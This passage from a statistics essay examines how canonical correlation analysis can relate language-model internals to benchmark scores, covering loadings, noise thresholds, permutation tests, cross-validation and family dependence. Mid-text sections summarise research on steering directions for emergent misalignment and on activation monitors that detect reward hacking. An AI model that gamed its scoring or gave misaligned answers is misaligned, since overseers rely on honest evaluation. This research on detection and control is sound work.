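Even a high winning score would leave the model-level question open. Although the test problems are new, every type of model in the test set also appears in the public validation data, so a system can learn patterns specific to those models. The outcome is also a single yes or no for each combination. CCA could instead relate a model's internals on a problem to a vector of accuracies, one for each type of change, and show whether the same internals are associated with robustness to both new numbers and new wording. Each row of that analysis would be a problem-model pair, because about eight models are far too few to use one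 row per model.

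## What does a canonical direction mean?

A researcher who finds a high canonical correlation between internals and scores will usually want to name the direction, perhaps as "general robustness" or "sensitivity to new wording". Such a name may only summarise which measurements vary together, but readers can easily take it to mean that the network represents this property, or that a developer could raise the scores by strengthening it. Those stronger claims need more evidence, and canonical weights don't reliably show even which measurements vary together.

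### Weights and loadings

A loading is the correlation between one of the original measurements and a finished variate. Loadings differ from canonical weights when measurements within a set correlate with one another, as the scores on tasks A and B do in the earlier example with two features and two tasks. With each variate scaled to variance 1, the score side of that example looks like this:

| Score variate | Canonical correlation | Weights on A and B | Loadings on A and B |
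|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.559 | 0.559, 0.559 | 0.894, 0.894 |
| Difference | 0.447 | 1.118, −1.118 | 0.447, −0.447 |

For standardised scores, the loadings are $S_{yy}b$. For the sum, each loading is $0.559 + 0.6\times0.559 = 0.894$. For the difference, the loading on task A is $1.118 - 0.6\times1.118 = 0.447$. The difference has twice the weights of the sum but half the loadings. Because the task scores are correlated, much of A cancels much of B in the difference, and the remainder needs large weights to reach variance 1. The variate with the larger weights therefore accounts for less of the variance in the scores. Some weights and loadings equal the canonical correlations, but only by coincidence.

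A squared loading is the share of one task's variance that a variate accounts for. Averaged over the two tasks, this is 80 per cent for the sum and 20 per cent for the difference. The features predict each score variate only partly, so the share of score variance that they explain through pair $k$ is

$$\rho_k^2\cdot\frac1q\sum_{j=1}^{q}\ell_{jk}^2,$$

where $\ell_{jk}$ is the loading of task $j$. This reproduces the earlier figures of $0.3125\times0.8 = 25$ per cent for the sum and $0.2\times0.2 = 4$ per cent for the difference.

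A high canonical correlation can accompany low explained variance, because the correlation ignores how much of the variance in the scores a variate covers. If the standardised scores on two tasks correlate 0.8, their sum covers 90% of the variance and their difference 10%, even when the difference is the first canonical variate. Reporting only the first pair would then leave out most of what the features explain.

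Explained variance also depends on which side is being explained, although CCA treats the two sides alike. In the example, the score variates explain 16 and 10 per cent of the variance in the features, while the feature variates explain 25 and 4 per cent of the variance in the scores.

A feature of the model's internals can get a large weight without being related to the scores. Brain-imaging researchers have the same problem when they predict behaviour from connections between brain regions. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives an example with two connections. One equals the behaviour minus some noise, and the other equals the noise. Their sum is the behaviour, so both get a weight of 1, although the second is unrelated to the behaviour.

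The usual remedy, from Haufe and colleagues, is to multiply the weights by the features' covariance matrix, which gives each feature's covariance with the prediction. This covariance is zero for the connection that is pure noise. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* describes the weights as a backward model, which extracts a signal from the data, and the transformed weights as a forward model, which describes how the signal appears in the data. In CCA with standardised features and a variate of variance 1, the transformed weights are the loadings.

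The same happens in the earlier two-unit layer, where unit 2 only cancels noise in unit 1. When the noise in the two units has a correlation of 0.9, the weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.9 and the loadings are 0.77 and 0.

Loadings can mislead in the opposite way. A feature that adds nothing to the prediction may have a high loading because it correlates with one that does. If a variate mainly tracks model size, for example, almost anything that grows with size will load on it. Loadings are better than weights for judging what a variate resembles, but a researcher still needs the weights to compute the variate's value for a new model.

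### What the data leave undetermined

The sign of a canonical pair is arbitrary because reversing every weight on both sides leaves the correlation unchanged, so only the relative signs carry information. When Uurtio and colleagues solved one simulated problem with two standard algorithms, the second pair came out with opposite signs. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses a related method and avoids the issue by interpreting only the size of each transformed weight. In the two-task example, that would erase the contrast between A and B. It is better to flip each pair so that its score loadings are positive on average or, when the average is zero, so that one chosen task has a positive loading.

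When two canonical correlations are equal, the directions are arbitrary too. In the two-task example, this happens when the correlation between the tasks is about 0.724, which makes both canonical correlations 0.54. One solution still pairs feature 1 with the sum of the scores and feature 2 with their difference. An equally good solution pairs the sum of the two features with a variate that loads 0.92 on A and 0.39 on B, and their difference with a variate that loads 0.39 on A and 0.92 on B. Someone might interpret the first solution as a general ability and a trade-off, and the second as a separate ability for each task. The data fit both descriptions equally well, and predictions that use both pairs are the same under either solution.

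Exact ties are rare in real samples, but if the gap between two correlations is small relative to sampling error, the fit may return almost any mixture of the two pairs. Wu and colleagues prove that their sparse method recovers the canonical directions only up to a rotation. All the true correlations in their simulations are equal, so they judge each method by the subspace it finds rather than by individual directions. A researcher who finds near-ties in a model-level analysis should likewise interpret the nearly tied pairs together.

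Weights are also unstable when features correlate strongly. If two features correlate 0.95 with each other and each correlates 0.50 with a single score, both get a weight of 0.51. If sampling error changes the correlations with the score to 0.52 and 0.48, the weights become 1.26 and −0.28, and the second feature now appears harmful. The loadings change much less, from 0.99 for both features to 1.00 and 0.92. Using more models reduces such swings in the weights.

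A sparsity penalty can hide this instability. Wu and colleagues warn that their method tends to select one variable from a highly correlated group, usually the one most strongly associated with the other set of variables, even when every variable in the group belongs in the true relation. A weight of zero is therefore weak evidence that a feature is irrelevant. Wu and colleagues suggest choosing one representative of each group in advance, or using a penalty that keeps correlated variables together.

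### Relating a direction to readable features

One way to interpret a direction is to run CCA between the model's internals and features that people already understand. Wu and colleagues did this for document embeddings, the vectors that a language model produces to represent whole texts. Each row of their data was a post from one of 20 internet newsgroups. $X$ held the post's embedding, a vector of about 750 numbers, and $Y$ held scores for common words, which are higher when a word is frequent in that post and rare in the others. In the analysis they interpret, they used 3,000 posts and 1,000 words and kept ten canonical pairs.

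The words with the largest weights were often easy to summarise. One direction separated posts about computer hardware, with words such as "disk" and "scsi", from posts about operating systems and graphics, with words such as "windows" and "version". Another separated political posts about guns or general policy from those about the Middle East. An older sparse method gave similar variates up to a sign flip, so the pattern is less likely to be an artefact of one algorithm. However, two other sparse methods, including the popular one by Witten and colleagues, mixed the topics and gave no clear axes. An unreadable direction may therefore be caused by the estimator rather than the embedding.

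These results show that linear combinations of the embedding follow recognisable topics, but the topics may not be the best description, because CCA could only describe the embedding using the words it was given. If document length or writing style mattered more, it would appear only through words correlated with it. Choosing a label after looking at the top words can also lead researchers to see the topic they hoped to find. A stricter test would be to fix the label first and then check whether people can use it to predict which new documents score highly.

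In a model-level analysis, the readable features could be parameter count, the amount of training data or the share of that data that is code. If a variate of internals correlates 0.95 with the logarithm of parameter count, "size" is a better name for it than "robustness".

### Testing whether a direction carries over

A direction fitted to one quantity may predict another just as well, in which case naming it after the first quantity is too narrow. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) tested this with PLS in four Llama and Qwen models in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*. They asked the models questions such as when a person was born or started working, recorded the activations at the last token, and fitted a separate PLS predictor for each attribute on 1,000 examples. They then applied each predictor to activations from questions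 about other attributes, using 402 people and 777 places not in the fitting data.

The predictor fitted to the year people started working predicted their birth year better than the predictor fitted to birth year did. These years are hard to separate, since they correlate 0.98 across about 8,000 people in Wikidata, the public database that Takagi and colleagues used. They therefore computed partial correlations, which remove the influence of one other attribute. For a prediction $\hat y$, its target $y$ and another attribute $z$, the partial correlation is

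$$r(\hat y,y\mid z)=\frac{r(\hat y,y)-r(\hat y,z)\,r(y,z)}{\sqrt{\big(1-r(\hat y,z)^2\big)\big(1-r(y,z)^2\big)}}.$$

They call it fidelity when $y$ is the attribute used for fitting and $z$ is the other one, and contamination when the roles are swapped and the predictions come from questions about the other attribute. In Llama 3.1 8B, the birth-year predictor had a peak fidelity above 0.3 and contamination below 0.2, while the career-start predictor had fidelity below 0.2 and contamination above 0.4. Takagi and colleagues conclude that the models encode birth year more strongly and mix career start up with it.

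The figures for years are sensitive to small changes because the attributes overlap so much. If predictions correlate 0.90 with both years, the partial correlation is 0.21, but it falls to 0.10 if the correlation with the other year rises to 0.91. The results for places are more reliable, since area and population correlate only 0.57 in the Wikidata sample. The population predictor had a fidelity above 0.7 and contamination below 0.3, while the area predictor had a fidelity below 0.6 and contamination above 0.4. The area direction therefore also carries information about population, and naming it after area alone would be misleading.

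Takagi and colleagues point out that their method handles only one confounding attribute at a time, but a model-level analysis would usually have to account for several at once.

They also found that the number read from a direction can change without a matching change in the model's output. They placed eight questions and answers about other people or places before the real question, and the number that PLS predicted from the activations shifted towards the average of those irrelevant answers. This prediction was more closely related to the irrelevant answers than to the model's own answer, and the gap was wider in larger models. Predicting a number well from a direction therefore doesn't show how much the model relies on that direction.

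### Changing the direction

To find out whether a network uses a direction, a researcher has to intervene on that direction and observe the output. A direction in activation space has one entry per unit of a layer, so the researcher can add it to that layer's activations while the network runs. The direction from a model-level analysis usually has one entry per summary feature, such as the largest attention weight that any head gives to the previous token. No layer contains a vector of these features, so the researcher can't add the direction to a layer's activations. Instead, the researcher has to train or edit models so that the feature changes, and then measure their scores. This test matters because heads that predict a rule can work against it, as some did in the bracket networks of Li and colleagues.

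The exception is a population of fine-tunes from one base model, where each model is described by the average activation of each unit in a layer. The fitted direction then has one entry per unit, so it can be added to that layer's activations. But it describes how the models differ from one another, and whether adding it to one model would reproduce those differences has to be tested.

The researcher's choice of which vector to add also matters. The weights are designed to read a value and may include units that only cancel noise. The covariances between the units and the variate describe how the activations differ when the value is higher. With a two-class label, these covariances are proportional to the difference between the class means. In the two-unit layer, adding the difference in means would change only unit 1, whereas adding the weights would also change unit 2, whose mean is the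 same in both classes.

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, uses interventions to compare networks. The method learns a rotation for each network that collects the information driving its behaviour into a few coordinates, then copies those coordinates from one network into the other. If $h_1$ is the activation vector in the receiving network and $h_2$ the one in the source, the new vector is

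$$h_{\text{new}}=Q_1^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q_1h_1+D\,Q_2h_2\big].$$

$Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the rotations, up to a scale factor, and $D$ selects the coordinates to copy. The score is the proportion of new trials on which the receiving network then behaves correctly given what it received. Grant tests the swap in both directions and reports the worse result.

The main task was to read between 1 and 20 tokens and then produce the same number of responses. If a swap works, the receiving network continues from the other network's count. Swapping as few as four dimensions transferred the behaviour between recurrent networks, which carry a single state vector from token to token. Model stitching, an older method that maps one network's activations into another, needed only two. Grant argues that stitching is too lenient, because it replaces the whole vector and can draw on activity that the source network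 itself does not use.

CKA and a related similarity score were fairly high for the hidden states of a recurrent network and a Transformer, but swapping states between the two transferred little behaviour. Earlier work had found that such Transformers recompute the count from previous tokens at every step, so changing one state does not change their count. A high CKA score may therefore reflect a count present in both states without predicting the effect of a swap. Grant did not test CCA, but CCA also does not measure whether a network uses the directions CCA finds.

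Even a successful intervention on a direction does not show that it is the only one that affects the behaviour. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found a direction that caused misaligned answers when they added it to a chat model. Removing the same direction from a misaligned fine-tune of that model removed the misalignment, and this also worked on other misaligned fine-tunes of the model. But they could also induce misalignment with a vector almost perpendicular to the first (cosine 0.04).

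### A mapped direction that fails its controls

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, tried to move such a direction between model families. He fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters (Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral) on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. For each model, he averaged the final-layer activations over 115 prompts before and after fine-tuning, then subtracted the first mean from the second. He measured spillover, the number of those prompts to which a model responded with code or references to insecure programming. This measure of misalignment is narrow because a harmful answer without code does not count, and 15 of the prompts were about coding anyway.

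Syed mapped directions from one family to another by using ridge regression to predict the target model's activations from the source model's activations on the same prompts. If $W$ is the fitted matrix, a source direction $v$ becomes $vW$ in the target. He then took the fine-tuned target and subtracted either the target's own direction or the mapped one. The table shows the change in spillover for every mapping that reduced it by at least two responses.

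| Target | Own direction | Mapped directions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 70 to 32 | 70 to 27 (from Gemma) |
| Llama | 83 to 32 | 79 to 33 (from Qwen), 79 to 56 (from Gemma), 82 to 69 (from Ministral) |
| Ministral | 55 to 17 | 55 to 30 (from Qwen), 55 to 35 (from Gemma) |
| Gemma | 49 to 28 | – |

Syed compared each direction with a random direction and an orthogonal direction of the same length, and counted it as specific only if every control produced less than half its reduction. In Qwen, Llama and Ministral, the models' own directions passed. Gemma's failed against one random direction and passed against three others. All six mapped directions failed against a random direction, and five also failed against an orthogonal one. Without these controls, the mapped directions would have looked like evidence that different model families share a direction for misalignment.

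The failures are probably due to the length of the mapped vector. Random controls changed spillover by at most 2 responses when Syed tested Llama's own direction, but a random control reduced it by at least 23 when he tested the direction mapped from Qwen. These controls acted on the same fine-tuned Llama and differed mainly in length, because each was matched to the vector it was compared with. The mapped vector was therefore probably so long that a change of that size in almost any direction would disrupt the habit of writing code. A mapped direction could fail the test and still have a specific effect, because a control only had to achieve half of the reduction, but the experiment gives no good evidence of such an effect.

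Directions that separated activations more accurately also did not always change behaviour more. Syed measured how accurately each mapped direction distinguished the target's activations before and after fine-tuning. The four most accurate directions, at 90 to 93 per cent, reduced spillover by 0, 0, 13 and 20 responses, while two others, at 77 per cent, reduced it by 43 and 46. If CCA were used to map directions between models, the result would need the same controls.

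### Is prediction enough?

Many uses of a canonical direction do not require it to be a cause. A developer choosing which of 50 checkpoints to test thoroughly only needs a variate that ranks them better than chance. Internals may also give an earlier warning than behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on mixtures of correct and incorrect data. An internal feature that the paper calls a toxic persona was already more active when 5 per cent of the data was incorrect, but misaligned answers appeared only at somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* applies linear classifiers to activations to estimate, token by token, whether a model is exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. Such a monitor can be useful even if changing the same features would not stop the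 behaviour.

Syed makes a similar distinction, recommending mapped directions for screening unfamiliar models but not for correcting them. The evidence for screening is still thin, because the mapped directions only distinguished a fine-tuned model from its original, and an auditor has to distinguish harmful fine-tunes from harmless ones. Syed did train one Qwen model on secure code as a check and reports an effect of exactly zero. Fine-tuning on any data normally shifts activations at least slightly, so the check should be repeated.

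The main objection to relying on prediction alone is that a correlation may disappear when models change. If a feature predicts good scores only because one laboratory's models have both the feature and good scores, it will fail on models from elsewhere. Testing the variate on new models of the kind it will be used for can reveal this failure without any intervention.

Such a test does not help once developers train models to have a high value on the variate, because this training changes how the feature and the scores are related. Developers can therefore use a direction to choose between existing models as long as its predictions hold up, but they need evidence from interventions before using it as a training target.

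## How many models are needed before the correlation is more than noise?

CCA picks the best match from very many weighted sums, so its first correlation is well above zero even when the two sets are unrelated. The size of this chance correlation depends on the number of models $n$, features $p$ and tasks $q$.

### Correlations from pure noise

Too few models produce perfect correlations for the same reason as too few inputs do when comparing two wide layers: the centred columns have only $n-1$ dimensions to fill. If $p+q$ exceeds $n-1$, at least

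$$p+q-(n-1)$$

canonical correlations are exactly 1. With 40 models, 30 features and 12 tasks, at least three correlations are perfect, even if every number in both matrices is random.

Using fewer columns gets rid of the perfect correlations but not of the problem. When $n$, $p$ and $q$ are all large and the two sets are independent, the largest squared correlation approaches

$$\rho_{\max}^2=\left(\sqrt{c_1(1-c_2)}+\sqrt{c_2(1-c_1)}\right)^2,\qquad c_1=\frac pn,\quad c_2=\frac qn,$$

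as long as $c_1+c_2$ is below 1. This limit comes from random matrix theory, and statisticians usually trace it to Kenneth Wachter's work around 1980. It agrees with two simpler results. At $c_1+c_2=1$ it equals 1, which is where the perfect correlations begin. With a single outcome and many models, it is close to $p/n$, the $R^2$ that a regression on $p$ random features typically reaches.

For 100 models, 20 features and 5 tasks, the formula gives a correlation of $0.436+0.200$, or about 0.64. Noise datasets of this size typically give a slightly lower value, about 0.6, but roughly one in twenty exceeds 0.66. The table gives the limit for this design and for the earlier example with five features and eight tasks.

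| Independent models | 5 features, 8 tasks | 20 features, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 500 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

When $n$ is much larger than $p$ and $q$, the limit is close to $(\sqrt p+\sqrt q)/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many models. Ridge and sparse penalties make it harder to fit noise but do not prevent it.

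Regressing other variables out of both matrices raises the chance correlation further, because each column regressed out removes a dimension. Suppose a researcher with 40 models, five features and eight tasks regresses out in-distribution accuracy, model size and membership of ten model families. These variables take up 11 columns, which reduces the effective number of models from 40 to 29 and raises the chance correlation from 0.73 to 0.83.

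### Evidence from brains and behaviour

Neuroscientists have studied this problem in data where each row is a person, $X$ holds brain measures and $Y$ holds behavioural measures. Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, simulated datasets with a known true correlation and weights. In small samples, the correlation in the fitted data was too high, and the cross-validated correlation was too low by a similar amount. Weights from separate small samples had almost no similarity. With a true correlation of 0.3, CCA needed about 50 people per feature (counting the columns of both matrices) to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the relation and to keep errors in the correlation, weights and loadings below 10 per cent.

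Published CCA studies usually have far fewer people per feature than they need. Helmer and colleagues collected 100 CCA results from 31 publications, most with fewer than ten people per feature. The number of people per feature alone explained 83 per cent of the variance in the reported correlations, even though the studies covered many kinds of brain and behavioural data. This is consistent with overfitting accounting for much of the correlations' size.

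In *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile*, Wang, McPherson and colleagues (2026) used data on 40,514 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health database, and tested the fitted weights on people left out of the fit. They reduced 162 brain measures and 43 cognitive measures to 20 principal components each. When they fitted the weights to 50 people, the first correlation averaged 1.00 in those people and −0.03 in new people. They had also regressed out 18 other variables, which probably left so few dimensions that a perfect fit was guaranteed.

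The correlation in new people rose with sample size. Across all four groups that Wang and colleagues analysed, it reliably exceeded the correlation from data with shuffled rows only once the sample reached 487 people. Most groups had a significant first correlation in smaller samples, but without strong loadings for both the brain and the cognitive measures. At the largest sample sizes, the correlation in new people was between 0.27 and 0.33. It also varied by group. With 487 people, it averaged 0.24 among those with a history of psychoactive substance use and 0.15 among healthy people, who needed a sample of 1,116 to reach 0.24.

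A sample of 487 gives about 12 people per component, far fewer than Helmer and colleagues recommend. Helmer and colleagues required small errors in all the estimates, while Wang and colleagues asked when the correlation exceeded chance and the strongest loadings settled into a consistent order. With 487 people, the test correlations were still well below their final values.

Comparing published correlations with the noise limit helps explain which ones replicate. In *Stability test of canonical correlation analysis for studying brain‐behavior relationships* (2021), Yang, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly split 936 people into halves and ran CCA on each half. Nakua and colleagues did the same with more than 9,000 children from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, relating the thickness of 68 brain regions to either cognitive tests or parents' reports of behaviour problems.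 The noise limits below come from the formula above and are approximate for the ABCD data, where the analysis used rank correlations.

| Data | People | Brain and behaviour columns | Noise limit | First correlation | Loadings in separate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang: grey matter, all measures | 468 | 50 + 50 | 0.62 | 0.89 | Similar (correlation 0.84) |
| Yang: without sex, height and weight | 468 | 50 + 50 | 0.62 | 0.65 | Weakly similar (0.32) |
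| Nakua: cognitive tests | 9,034 | 68 + 7 | 0.11 | 0.21 | Similar (0.6 to 0.8) |
| Nakua: behaviour problems | 9,191 | 68 + 11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | Not reproducible |
| Nakua: children with most problems | 1,016 | 68 + 11 | 0.36 | 0.33 | Not reproducible |

The two results clearly above the noise limit replicated, and the three close to it did not. A correlation of 0.65 can therefore be weaker evidence than one of 0.21. Subgroup analyses are easy to misread for the same reason. In the last row, the correlation rises from 0.13 to 0.33 among children with the most problems, but noise alone would produce a correlation about that large in a sample of that size, so the rise is not good evidence of a stronger relation in the group of most interest.

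Yang and colleagues warn that moderate correlations remained unstable even with more than 40 people per variable, but that ratio counts only the ten brain components. With the 50 behavioural components included, the 468 people come to fewer than eight per variable, so the result does not conflict with the recommendation of about 50.

Nakua and colleagues also ran PLS on the same data. Its first pair was similar to CCA's for the cognitive tests. For behaviour problems, where the relation was weak, the two methods gave different first pairs, and neither replicated.

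### From people to models

Noise affects canonical correlations in the same way whether the rows of the data are people or models. Background variables can also dominate the result in both cases. In Yang and colleagues' data, sex, height and weight produced most of the strong, stable correlation. Wang and colleagues chose not to regress out age because earlier work had found that doing so brought canonical correlations between brain and behaviour close to zero. Model size could have the same effect among language models, producing a first canonical pair that replicates well but reflects little more than larger models scoring higher.

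The sample sizes themselves do not carry over, because the relation between internals and scores may be much stronger than 0.3. Researchers can measure a model's accuracy on thousands of test items, whereas a person's score on a short cognitive test is noisy. Large-sample theory gives a rough way to adjust the numbers. If there is only one true pair, with correlation $\rho$, the sampling variance of its weights is roughly proportional to

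$$\frac{1-\rho^2}{n\,\rho^2}.$$

If an analysis needs 50 rows per column at a true correlation of 0.3, this suggests it needs about 15 at 0.5 and 5 at 0.7. An analysis with five features and eight tasks has 13 columns, so it would need about 650, 190 or 70 models, respectively. These are only planning figures, because nobody knows the true correlation in advance and estimating a second canonical pair usually takes more data.

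They also assume independent rows, and this is where models differ most from people. The people in these studies are mostly unrelated, while many language models are closely related. But a researcher with enough computing power can train new models as needed, and if the models are small, this is a cheaper way to add rows than recruiting people.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates the chance level directly, without relying on a large-sample formula. The researcher keeps the features in place, shuffles the rows of scores so that each model gets another model's scores, and runs the analysis again. If $b$ of $B$ shuffles give a first correlation at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

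$$\frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

Each shuffle must repeat every step that used the scores, including choosing features and setting a penalty. Otherwise, the real analysis has more freedom to fit noise than the shuffled ones, and the p-value comes out too small.

Later pairs are harder to test than the first. Nakua and colleagues tested pair $k$ by adding up the squared correlations from that pair to the last and comparing the total with the same total in shuffled data. The shuffled data contain no real relation, so their first pair captures the strongest noise correlation. In the real data, the first pair captures a genuine relation, and the strongest noise correlation moves to the second. The second pair can then score higher than the shuffled second pairs even if it is pure noise. This may be one reason their method found six of a possible seven pairs significant for the cognitive tests, although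 only the first had reproducible CCA loadings.

A better procedure removes the earlier pairs before shuffling:

1. Test the first pair as above, and stop if it is not significant.
2. Replace the features with all $p$ of their canonical variates, including those without a partner among the scores, and replace the scores with all $q$ of theirs.
3. Drop the first variate from each side, shuffle the rows of one side, and run CCA on what is left. Compare the real second correlation with the highest correlation in each shuffle.
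4. Continue in the same way, dropping one more pair each time, until a pair is not significant.

A correlation can be significant even when the CCA weights are too unstable to use. Helmer and colleagues found a significant first pair of canonical variates in brain scans from 948 people in the Human Connectome Project, but the weights from separate subsamples hardly agreed. The analysis used 200 components, so it had fewer than five people per component.

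### Cross-validation with every step inside the folds

Cross-validation can set the penalty and also test whether the fitted weights work on new models. The test is valid only if the held-out models had no influence on the fit, so standardisation, regressing out other variables, computing principal components, feature selection and the choice of penalty must all use only the training models. Wang and colleagues did this for their preprocessing and feature selection.

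Feature selection biases the result most when it is done outside the cross-validation folds. Suppose a researcher has 40 models and 10,000 candidate features, all unrelated to the scores. The best single feature for any given score will still have a correlation of nearly 0.6 with it. If the researcher picks that feature using all 40 models and cross-validates afterwards, it will also seem to predict the score in the held-out models, because those models were used to select it.

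Vieira, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate brain-behaviour associations in psychiatric disorders*, describe a depression study that selected brain and behavioural features that were correlated in the whole sample, then ran CCA on them. A replication that selected features within the cross-validation did not reproduce the result. It differed in other ways too, so the leak of test data into feature selection may not be the whole explanation. Of the 39 studies they reviewed, Vieira and colleagues judged 80 per cent to be at high risk of bias because they had too few people per feature, and 68 per cent because they tested the relation only on the data used to fit it.

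Even in a fairly good design, the first correlation can be higher in the fitted data than in held-out data. In one example with 842 people and 16 columns, or about 53 people per column, it averaged 0.28 in the fitted data and 0.21 in held-out data. Reporting both is useful because the fitted figure tends to be too high and the held-out figure too low.

The held-out correlation is very noisy when there are few models. For eight held-out models and no true relation, its standard error is about 0.38. Repeating the cross-validation with different folds averages out the variation from any one split, but it does not add models. To test whether the average correlation is above chance, the researcher should rerun the entire cross-validation on each set of shuffled scores. Even then, the result applies only to new models on the same tasks. Testing generalisation to new tasks requires holding out tasks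 as well.

### Stability of the weights

The bootstrap estimates how much the weights or loadings would change with a different sample of models. The researcher draws $n$ rows with replacement, refits CCA, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. Because the signs are arbitrary, the researcher must align each fit with the original. Nakua and colleagues called a variable stable if the middle 95 per cent of its bootstrap loadings excluded zero.

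Vieira and colleagues recommend also measuring the stability of the whole pattern, for instance by averaging the cosine similarity between the weight vectors from different fits. In their example, the average reached 0.79 in the full sample. The features should be on the same scale, or the cosine will mostly reflect those with the largest weights.

A bootstrap sample drawn from 40 models contains only about 25 different ones on average, which leaves about 24 dimensions after centring. With 20 features and 5 tasks, CCA will then usually find a perfect correlation, and the weights can't be used to judge the stability of the original fit. Fitting on random subsets has the same problem, so a study of this size needs fewer features or tasks, or more models.

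Stable weights can also be wrong. In simulations by Helmer and colleagues, PLS weights agreed fairly well across small samples but were far from the true weights. They were biased towards the first principal component of each set of variables, which may be unrelated to the other set. A researcher using PLS should check how closely the weights match the first principal component before treating their stability as evidence that they are accurate.

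### Random neurons as a baseline

Shuffling the scores tests whether the features are related to them at all, while replacing the chosen features with random ones tests whether the choice of features matters. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* used the second test in comparing 23 language models on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated beliefs. It substituted random neurons from the same models for those whose activity distinguished sycophantic from other answers.

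When neurons were chosen and compared by their activations, the mean canonical correlation was 0.515, compared with 0.222 for random neurons. When they were chosen and compared by how much each contributes to its layer's output, it was 0.648, compared with 0.233. Neurons that were not selected for sycophancy therefore still give a correlation of about 0.2. This baseline may reflect overfitting as well as real similarities in how models process the same text.

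The comparison still favours the selected neurons, because a classifier chose them in both models to predict the same labels. If one variable in each model correlates 0.9 with the label, the two must correlate at least 0.62 with each other, whatever else the models have in common. The selected neurons do share more than random ones, but part of the gap in correlation follows from the selection. A stricter baseline would use random neurons that predict some unrelated label as well as the selected ones do.

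The rows here are examples rather than models, but the same check works when the rows are models. A researcher could replace five chosen summaries of attention with five summaries of randomly chosen heads, computed in the same way, and repeat this many times. If the random summaries predict held-out scores equally well, the chosen ones may only reflect model size, training data or model family, which affect the whole network.

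### Why related models are not independent rows

Models with a common origin tend to have similar internals. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, the mean canonical correlation between the selected neurons' activations was 0.480 for models from different families, 0.627 for models from the same family, and 0.754 for a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Related models often have similar scores too, so ten fine-tunes of one base model provide much less information about how internals relate to scores than ten unrelated models do.

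If a family's models share both unusual internals and unusual scores, the coincidence appears in every one of its rows. Let $m$ be the number of models per family, and let $r_x$ and $r_y$ be the shares of variance in a feature and in a score that lie between families. For an unrelated feature and score, the variance of their sample correlation is about

$$\frac{1+(m-1)\,r_x r_y}{n}.$$

Suppose 100 models come from ten families of ten, and differences between families account for 90% of the variance in each of the two variables being correlated. The variance of the sample correlation is then 8.3 times what it would be if the models were independent, so the 100 models provide about as much information as 12 independent ones.

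CCA makes the problem worse because it searches for chance matches between family averages. After centring, the averages of ten families span only nine dimensions, so the subspaces spanned by five features and eight tasks must share at least four. CCA can then match the family averages perfectly even if internals and scores are unrelated. Differences within families lower the correlation only to around 0.9, still well above the noise limit of 0.49 for 100 independent models. This correlation would appear highly significant in a test that shuffles the 100 rows individually.

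The same applies to seeds of one configuration and to checkpoints of one training run, and Haralovic and colleagues gave a similar warning about their 3,000 MedSAM observations. The simplest remedy is to keep one model per family, as Nakua and colleagues did when they kept only one child from each set of siblings. To use all the models, the researcher has to treat the family as the unit in every test:

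- **Permutation:** Move each family's scores as a block to another family of the same size. If sizes differ, average each family into one row first. For checkpoints, exchange whole runs and keep the training steps matched, so that the shuffled data retain any shared upward trend.
- **Cross-validation:** Besides keeping each family in a single fold, put several families in each test fold, because a fold with only one can show nothing about differences between families.
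- **Bootstrap:** Draw whole families with replacement, not single models.

Shuffling by family limits how small a p-value can be. Four families can be arranged in only 24 ways, so the p-value cannot fall below about 0.04. Five families can be arranged in 120 ways, which lowers the limit to about 0.008. If there are too few families, the researcher can test the narrower question of whether differences in internals within a family go with differences in scores. For seeds or separate fine-tunes, the researcher subtracts each family's average from both matrices and shuffles scores only among members of the same family. A positive result would help in choosing between fine-tunes of a known base, but it would not show that the relation holds between bases.

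Models with the same starting weights clearly belong to one family, but models trained on much the same data, or on one another's outputs, may also be too similar to treat as independent. Repeating the analysis with broader families, such as all models from one developer, shows whether the result depends on how the families are defined.

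## How can shared generalisation be told from task-specific variation?

Holding out whole model families shows whether a correlation between internals and scores carries over to new models. But the new models' scores still come from the tasks used in the fit, so even a strong correlation in these models may not hold on new tasks.

### Weights fitted to particular tasks

CCA fits the score-side weights to the tasks the researcher chose. If two of eight tasks differ only in answer format, the strongest pair of canonical variates may reflect how well models handle that format. The correlation will replicate in new models, which will differ in the same way, but it does not apply to tasks that do not use the format.

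Near-duplicate tasks make this worse. Plain CCA does not give a skill extra weight just because more tasks measure it, as PLS does, but copies still make a skill more likely to dominate the first canonical pair, because combining them averages out measurement error. Suppose two unrelated skills each correlate 0.5 with a different feature, and 30 per cent of the variance in every task score is error. One task measures the first skill, and eight near-copies measure the second. The single task's score correlates 0.42 with its feature, while the average of the eight scores correlates 0.49 with theirs. The first canonical pair then describes the second skill only because the researcher measured it eight times.

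### Adding a third task

In the earlier example with two features and two tasks, feature 1 correlated with the sum of the scores on tasks A and B, with a canonical correlation of 0.559, and feature 2 correlated with their difference, at 0.447. Because the population was very large, both correlations would hold in new models.

Suppose the researcher tests the same models on task C, whose scores correlate 0.35 with feature 1 and 0 with feature 2. Scores on C have a standard deviation of 10 points, as they do on A and B. A model one standard deviation higher on feature 1 then scores on average 3.5 points higher on C, but feature 2 does not help predict scores on C.

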